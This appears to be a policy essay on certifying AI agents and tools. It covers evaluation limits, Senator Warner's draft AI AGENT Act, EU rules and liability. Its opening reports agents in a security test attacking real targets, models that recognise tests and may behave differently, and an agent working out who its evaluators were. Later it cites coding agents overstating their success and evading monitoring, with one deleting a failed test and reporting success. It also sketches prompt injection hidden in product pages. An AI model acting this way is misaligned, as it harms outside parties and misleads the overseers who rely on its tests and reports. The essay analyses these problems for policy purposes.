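A telephone draws the same current in a laboratory as in a kitchen, but the examiner of an AI model also has to check whether it behaves the same way when it appears to be under test. AISI has direct experience of this problem. On 28 July 2026 its security staff noticed unusual data transfers from its research systems, and the *Incident Report* explains that agents in a routine cybersecurity test had been acting against real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the agents access to the open internet and switched off some safety filters.

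One of the agents, running Claude Mythos 5, submitted malicious code to a real software project. It wrote in its reasoning that the website hosting the project was "genuinely real", but apparently still treated the project's developers as part of the test (iTnews). In this case, believing it was in a test may have made the model behave worse.

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that AISI's researchers were initially unsure when the agent had understood that its actions were real, or how far it had believed it was in a fictional test. On 23 October AISI published a further study, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, on why Mythos 5 had carried out the attack.

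The same uncertainty affects ordinary test results. In September AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The model might also attack real targets, or it might have attacked only because it detected that it was in a simulation and could not hurt anyone.

A newer model might attack less often in such a simulation and more often write that it is being tested. It may be better behaved, or it may have recognised the test and would act differently elsewhere. We cannot tell which from the lower attack rate alone, and more trials of the same kind would not help, because the model could recognise those too. A model can also recognise a test without saying so.

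Hiding the test is difficult. In April AISI reported putting an OpenClaw agent in an isolated environment on its research platform. Despite precautions, the agent identified AISI by name, worked out who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. A dishonest supplier wouldn't need such a clever model to detect a test. It could look for requests from the laboratory's network address and use a better model to answer them.

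Examiners also sometimes test a different product from the one on sale. When Anthropic assessed four other incidents in which its models reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests, it noted that the models had run without the safeguards of its released versions, as is standard for such tests. This is a sensible way to learn what a model could do at its worst, but it doesn't measure how often customers would see the behaviour, because they use the model with the safeguards on.

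### Medicines and drivers are approved on statistics too

A supporter of approval can reply that society already accepts this kind of evidence. Nobody can predict from a molecule's structure how every patient will react to it, so companies test new medicines on samples of patients, and regulators approve them for stated conditions and doses. Driving examiners watch a learner for less than an hour and license that person for years. People aren't perfectly reliable either. Those who tried the original questions in Humanity's First Exam, once each, got 90.8 per cent right.

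The reply also addresses the problem of combinations. Pharmacologists find out which enzymes break down a new medicine, test it with a few medicines that affect those enzymes rather than with every existing medicine, and print warnings about the others. SkillProbe's labels are a rough attempt at the same thing. Driving examiners have always had to work with candidates who know they are being tested. The test shows that somebody can drive safely, and police, insurers and courts give drivers reasons to keep doing so.

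So varying answers are not a good reason to refuse a model approval altogether. The comparison works well for accidental failures by a fixed version of a model in a defined and sampled use. An approval might allow version 4 of "review_contract" to read English commercial leases in an application with no tool that can send messages, and record that it had no serious failures in 3,000 different leases. If the supplier changed the model or the customer connected an email tool, the approval would no longer apply. Similarly, BABT reportedly approved the GM870 modem card only inside a specified computer.

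The comparison is weaker in other respects. Attackers search for words that will make a model fail, and nothing in a patient's body searches for the dose that will make a medicine fail. A supplier can replace a model overnight, whereas enzymes work in much the same way from year to year. Unlike drivers, who make their mistakes separately, all copies of a model have the same weaknesses, so one successful attack may work on thousands of customers in the same afternoon.

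Medicines regulators rely on doctors to report suspected reactions after approval, as well as on trials, because trials can miss rare side effects. A trial of 3,000 patients has about a 74 per cent chance of missing a side effect that affects one patient in 10,000. AI agents can be monitored in use in a similar way. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions in which agents wrote software. About 2 per cent contained a severe case of an agent overstating its success, and about 2 per cent contained a severe case of an agent evading monitoring. In one session, an agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert, then reported the tests as converted.

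Zhang could find that case because the record included the agent's reasoning and its changes to the files, as well as its positive final message. A platform can keep such records for agents it runs itself. For "review_contract", it would have only the contract it sent and the opinion it received, unless the supplier agreed to share the rest of the record.

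## A legal right to connect, with certification: the draft AI AGENT Act and European law

At present, the supplier of an AI tool decides how much of its records to share, and the platform decides whether to list the tool. A law could take both decisions away from them. The AI AGENT Act is the closest proposal to Britain's combination of a standard socket and an approvals board. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, published a discussion draft of the act on 29 June 2026, according to his office's press release, *Warner Unveils Discussion Draft of Legislation to Create Innovative Market* (2026).

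The draft AI AGENT Act would let people use their own AI agents to act for them on large online platforms, such as shopping sites and social networks. It would not give a supplier the right to connect an email tool to ChatGPT or Claude.

Warner introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July, and it went to the Commerce Committee, according to the official record of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026). The committee does not appear to have acted on it by early December. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in January 2027. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine lists four main parts of the introduced bill: a right for users to delegate to an agent, access for registered agents, duties that agents owe their users, and a federal register. All four were in the June draft.

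### Registering an agent

Suppose a small company offers an agent that buys running shoes on a large shopping site. The draft *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Senator Mark Warner's office, 2026) would require the company to first register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection and competition agency. The FTC could accept the company's own statement that it meets the terms. The FTC or a recognised certifier would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration.

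The draft does not specify whether the agent may buy shoes during those 180 days. If it may, the scheme is self-declaration with a later check. Otherwise it is prior approval, which could take more than twice as long as BABT's typical eight to 12 weeks. In *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), Warner's office calls for a system "swift enough to approve innovative user services", which suggests prior approval.

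The company registers itself rather than each version of its agent. The draft does not require it to register again when it replaces the model inside the agent, although that can change the agent's behaviour completely.

People who run an agent only for themselves also count as providers. Someone running OpenClaw at home would have to register with the FTC before the agent could use a platform's official interface. In its *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section*, Warner's office justifies registration by pointing to malicious apps that pose as helpful ones, such as "This Is Your Digital Life", the app behind the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook users' data. That is a good reason to register companies with thousands of users, but a weak one for registering a hobbyist who is the agent's only user.

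A registered agent must protect its user's data, collect no more data than the task needs, take ordinary care and keep a real-time record of what it does. It must not benefit itself at the user's expense. The shoe agent could earn commission from sellers, but it would break this rule if it chose a worse pair to get it. Users cannot waive these protections by accepting terms of service.

### What a private certificate would do

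The FTC could recognise independent certifiers, which would publish standards at least as strict as these duties and periodically assess agents against them. A certifier may not belong to any one agent company or large platform, or get most of its revenue from one. The rule would still allow a certifier with three customers, each paying a third of its income, even if losing one would ruin the business. Agent companies could also choose the most lenient certifier. BABT relied on applicants' fees too, but no other board competed for them.

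A certificate creates a rebuttable presumption, which means the FTC assumes that a certified agent meets its duties until somebody produces evidence that it doesn't. If a user complained that the shoe agent had chosen badly, the certificate would initially count in the company's favour. A record showing that the agent had found the same pair at a lower price and ignored it could overcome the presumption.

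The certificate covers the agent's duties to its user. It would be less useful than a BABT approval in one respect, because the draft does not oblige a shopping site to accept it as proof that the agent meets the site's own security standards.

### When a platform could refuse

The shopping site would have to maintain an interface for agents on "fair, reasonable, and nondiscriminatory terms". If it had its own shopping agent, it would have to offer competitors a functionally equivalent interface. It could charge agents that made heavy demands, such as checking a price thousands of times an hour, but the fee would have to be proportionate to the cost, complexity and risk.

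The site could turn away an agent if the agent's provider had not registered, if the user had withdrawn consent, or if the agent repeatedly facilitated fraud or other malicious activity. It could also refuse an agent that failed the site's privacy and security standards, which the site would have to file with the FTC for publication. In that case, it would have to give the provider its reasons and send the FTC a report, which would become public with sensitive details removed.

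The company would then have 14 days to fix the problem, though this figure is in brackets in the draft and so is provisional. The site could keep the agent out in the meantime. The company could appeal to the FTC, which could order access if the refusal was arbitrary or unsupported by the site's own information.

This is much more than today's AI directories offer suppliers. But the draft sets no deadline for the FTC's decision, so a start-up could run out of money while waiting.

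A company could avoid registration by building an agent that controls the user's browser and appears to the site as the user. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill gives agents a separate way to connect but does not deal with agents of this kind. The site would have to detect them.

### Could the bill apply to AI platforms?

The draft could cover an AI platform, since its definitions include consumer-facing providers of "artificial intelligence services" whose product has more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. ChatGPT very probably has that many American users, though the draft does not specify whether non-paying users count as customers.

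OpenAI would then have to let another company's agent manage a user's ChatGPT account, for example by changing the account's settings. It would not have to admit another company's tool to its directory, because the draft gives rights to agents that represent users, not to components that the platform's model calls.

One clause could affect components indirectly. An agent may not transfer its authority to another company's software unless the user has specifically agreed, and that software then owes the user the same duties as the agent. The draft does not define a transfer of authority. Suppose Claude is registered as a user's agent on the shopping site and passes the order to an outside tool. Claude is probably transferring authority if the tool pays from the user's account, but not if it only compares prices.

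A law written for AI components could borrow several of the draft's provisions, but each would need something more.

| Provision in the June draft | Effect if applied to AI components | What it would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Published interface documents and notice of changes | Suppliers could build tools without a competitor's help | Little, since MCP already provides much of this |
| Functionally equivalent access | An outside email tool would get the same features as the platform's own | A way to tell whether the model favours the platform's tool |
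| Reasons for refusal and an outside appeal | A supplier could challenge a rejection before somebody other than its competitor | An appeal body that understands the platform's model |
| Certificate as a rebuttable presumption | A certified tool would get the benefit of the doubt | A rule that ends the certificate when the tool or model changes |
| Real-time records | Investigators could reconstruct what an agent did | Records from the supplier's computers as well as the platform's |

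Two other bills are closer to type approval of models. Warner announced both on 21 July, in *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026). Under the Secure AI Development Act, the National Security Agency would lead compulsory tests of the most advanced models before release. Under the SAFE AI Act, federal agencies could buy only models that had passed tests showing that they cannot generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images, although no number of passed tests can prove that a model is incapable of this.

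### Carterfone as an argument about AI

In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, the law professor Goodman (2026) calls Carterfone the regulatory precedent for the draft's open interface. Goodman also cites the later rules that let Americans keep their telephone numbers when they switched companies. Both gave customers a choice that a dominant company had denied them, and new markets followed.

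The comparison works well for the burden of proof. Carterfone stopped telephone companies from presuming that an outside device was harmful, and the draft would make platforms justify each refusal on security grounds. The comparison works less well for the agents' duties, because the American rules that followed Carterfone dealt mostly with measurable harm to the network, whereas Warner's draft requires an agent to be loyal to its owner, which can't be measured with an instrument.

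In *Testimony of Asad Ramzanali*, Ramzanali (2026) cited Carterfone to a Senate subcommittee to argue for a different rule. Ramzanali, who directs AI policy at a Vanderbilt University research centre, wants Congress to consider barring AI companies from discriminating unreasonably, in price, speed or quality, between similar customers that build products on their models. The testimony gives the example of Windsurf, a coding application that depended partly on Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic restricted Windsurf's access after press reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, while Anthropic's own coding product was growing.

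Ramzanali's rule as it stands would not cover plugins, because a plugin is something the model uses, whereas Windsurf was a customer of the model. But the conflict of interest is the same. A single dispute doesn't show how often AI companies act on that conflict, and a company may have a legitimate reason not to supply a business that its main competitor is buying.

A ban on discrimination also does nothing if a platform shuts everyone out. Boulos (2025), in *Digital Freedom Depends on Access Rights*, therefore argues for a specific right of access to the systems people depend on. Boulos reports that Amazon blocks ChatGPT and other AI tools, and that Salesforce changed its terms to stop companies such as Glean, which makes an AI search tool, from using data in Slack. Boulos considers antitrust law a poor remedy because it corrects abuses by monopolies, while refusing access is an industry-wide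 practice. Boulos is head of policy at Imbue, which builds AI agents and would benefit from such a right.

### Duties that nobody can yet verify

Goodman mainly objects that no one can yet check everything the draft requires. The draft depends on reliable records of what an agent did, but records of actions alone may not reveal a disloyal agent. An investigator would also want to know why the agent acted, and models cannot yet reliably explain their own reasoning. When several agents work together, it may be impossible to trace a bad result to the one responsible.

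The shoe agent illustrates another of Goodman's points. Its user may care about price, comfort, fashion and how the factory treats its workers, and may never have said which matters most. If the agent buys an expensive pair from a seller that pays commission, the purchase alone doesn't show whether the agent was disloyal or honestly guessed that this user preferred quality. An examiner could run the agent many times with and without the commission and compare its choices, which would show a general bias but not the reason for one purchase.

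Goodman doesn't think this is fatal, because law can push technology forward if the government has the capacity to support auditing and standards. The draft gives the National Institute of Standards and Technology 180 days to identify suitable protocols or write model standards. That should be enough time to agree on how an agent proves who authorised it, but it is very unlikely to be enough to learn how to verify an agent's loyalty.

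Goodman also doubts whether the FTC is independent enough to keep the register. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the President's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies. A president who disliked an agent company could now put pressure on the officials who decide whether it may operate, which would create a political conflict of interest rather than a commercial one like BT's.

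### The platforms' security case

Mandatory access gives attackers another way in. A seller could use prompt injection, for example by hiding a message in a product page that tells agents to buy more or reveal the customer's address. Davis Wright Tremaine adds that ordinary advertisers will also write for agents, and that their persuasion may be hard to distinguish from interference.

Even supporters of open systems accept that they are harder to secure. FitzGerald (2026), in *OpenClaw Shows AI Agents Don't Need to Be Vertically Integrated*, praises OpenClaw because users can change the underlying model with a one-line command and keep their memories and connections. But when one company supplies the whole system, it also handles the security, and users who combine separate parts must do more of that work themselves.

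The draft addresses part of this concern by letting platforms block a suspicious agent immediately, but they would not make the final decision on whether it stays blocked.

### Leaving approval to buyers and insurers

Lawmakers could also pass no law and let customers demand the assurance they want. Davis Wright Tremaine advises companies' lawyers to list every agent in use, limit what each can do, and write terms on security, record-keeping, incident reporting and liability into suppliers' contracts. Unlike a bank, a household can't insist on such terms.

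Private certification can extend some of the bank's protection to smaller customers. AIUC-1, for example, is a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that combines standards and audits with insurance. Private bodies can start before Congress acts and revise a standard without a rulemaking. British shop chains set a precedent when they kept demanding functional tests of telephones after 1995.

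Insurance gives a certifier a better incentive than fees do, because an insurer has to pay claims if it passes a bad product, while a laboratory paid by applicants mainly risks its reputation. But AI agents are hard to insure because they can all fail together. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1 per cent chance of a £100,000 claim in a year. If the failures are independent, claims will come to about £1 million in most years. If all the companies use the same model and one attack defeats it everywhere, the average is still £1 million, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and £100 million in the other. It would probably cap or exclude such losses, which are the losses that matter most.

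Liability insurance also covers only what the policyholder legally owes. If a tool harms a stranger and the law does not make anyone pay, the insurer loses nothing and has no reason to demand a safer tool. Private certification therefore depends on liability law to protect people who are not the supplier's customers.

### What European law asks of component suppliers

Article 25 of the European Union's AI Act directly mentions suppliers of tools and components used in high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. If the maker of a recruitment system buys a tool that extracts work histories from CVs, the two companies must agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the supplier will provide so that the maker can meet its own obligations under the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose AI model.

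The obligation depends on the use, so the same CV tool would fall outside Article 25 if a novelist used it to organise notes on characters. No outside body approves the tool under this article. The maker of the recruitment system remains responsible for the whole system, and for most high-risk uses the maker assesses its own compliance. This is closer to a telephone manufacturer's self-declaration than to BABT approval, with a contract that lets the manufacturer find out what is in the parts it buys. Such a contract for "review_contract", the outside model that gives opinions on contracts, could secure the records that MCP messages leave out.

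Article 25 also applies the maker's obligations to a customer that makes a general AI system high-risk by changing its intended purpose, for example by using it to rank job applicants.

The original starting date for uses such as recruitment was 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to 2 December 2027 at the latest, and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. On 19 May 2026 the Commission published non-binding draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, according to the law blog Inside Global Tech.

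### Interoperability and AI assistants in Europe

The Digital Markets Act comes closer to a right to connect. It applies to "gatekeepers", very large companies that the Commission has designated for particular services. Under Article 6(7), a gatekeeper must let outside suppliers use, free of charge, the same features of its operating system or virtual assistant that its own products use. It may take security measures only if they are strictly necessary and proportionate, and it must justify them.

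If the Commission designated an AI assistant as a "virtual assistant", the supplier of an outside calendar tool could demand the same access to the assistant's features that the assistant's maker gives its own calendar. Unlike Warner's draft, this would connect components to an AI platform, but it would not certify them.

So far the Commission has used the article mainly in the other direction, to help rival assistants reach telephones. In January 2026 it opened proceedings on how Google must give other companies' AI services access to the Android features that its own assistant, Gemini, uses, and on 27 April it issued draft measures. Apple, which has to follow the same article, objected that the draft measures treated the same software both as a feature to be opened and as a service that benefits from the opening, and that they extended access beyond the uses that a gatekeeper pursues with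 its own services. On Apple's reading, a rival could do whatever Gemini does on an Android telephone, but could not demand access for something Gemini has never done. That would protect Google from open-ended demands, but it would let Google decide which new kinds of assistant are possible.

In another dispute, Meta blocked rival AI assistants from WhatsApp in favour of its own. FitzGerald reports that the Italian Competition Authority and the Commission quickly imposed interim measures. Those cases used general competition law. FitzGerald observes that Meta's conduct was unusually visible, and that a platform that never opens up can exclude rivals without attracting an investigation. Rules written in advance should deal with such exclusion better, but Goodman notes that the Commission has found the interoperability rules hard to enforce against Meta and Apple.

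### Who pays when a certified component causes harm?

Warner's bill leaves this largely unanswered. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive booking than expected. The bill does not specify whether the user, the hotel, the booking site or the agent's company bears the loss. The June draft would set up a working group on harm from agents' mistakes, fraud and misuse, but its task is to protect businesses and the government, not users.

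The FTC could penalise the agent's company and would count each affected user as a separate violation. Users could complain to the FTC, but the draft gives them no new right to sue. A certificate would make the FTC's case harder to prove.

Other senators have proposed going further. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Josh Hawley, a Republican, plans a bill to make technology companies liable for attacks by AI agents, though much of his party and the White House oppose the idea. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators want to impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws.

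European law is more definite about some harms. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. A consumer must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the supplier was careless. If a certified email tool had a defect that destroyed a family's photographs, its supplier could have to pay. The directive would not by itself provide compensation if the tool sent private letters to a stranger, although data protection law might.

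The AI platform could also be liable if it authorised or consented to the connection with the defective tool. Under the directive's preamble, a manufacturer does not consent merely by making a connection technically possible. A platform that offers an open socket and checks nothing may therefore face less risk of liability than one that examines and approves tools, which is an unfortunate incentive. The directive deals better with drift. A supplier is usually not liable for a defect that appeared after the product left its control, but it can be if the defect came from a software update that it controlled.

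| Arrangement | Who bears the loss | Effect of approval or a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| British interim scheme (1981) | Supplier covers BT's losses | None; the supplier pays even though BT tested the telephone |
| Claude's directory | Supplier covers claims against Anthropic | Supplier still pays after Anthropic lists the tool |
| AI AGENT Act (June 2026 draft) | Unsettled between private parties; the FTC can penalise the agent's company | The FTC presumes that the agent met its duties |
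| EU Product Liability Directive | Supplier, and sometimes the platform, pays consumers for certain kinds of damage | No defence by itself; the platform's approval may help to make it liable |
| Private insurance | Insurer pays claims that the policy covers, up to its limit | May be a condition of cover or lower its price |

None of these arrangements automatically makes the certifier pay when it passes a dangerous component. An insurer that certifies its own customers comes closest, because it has to pay their claims.
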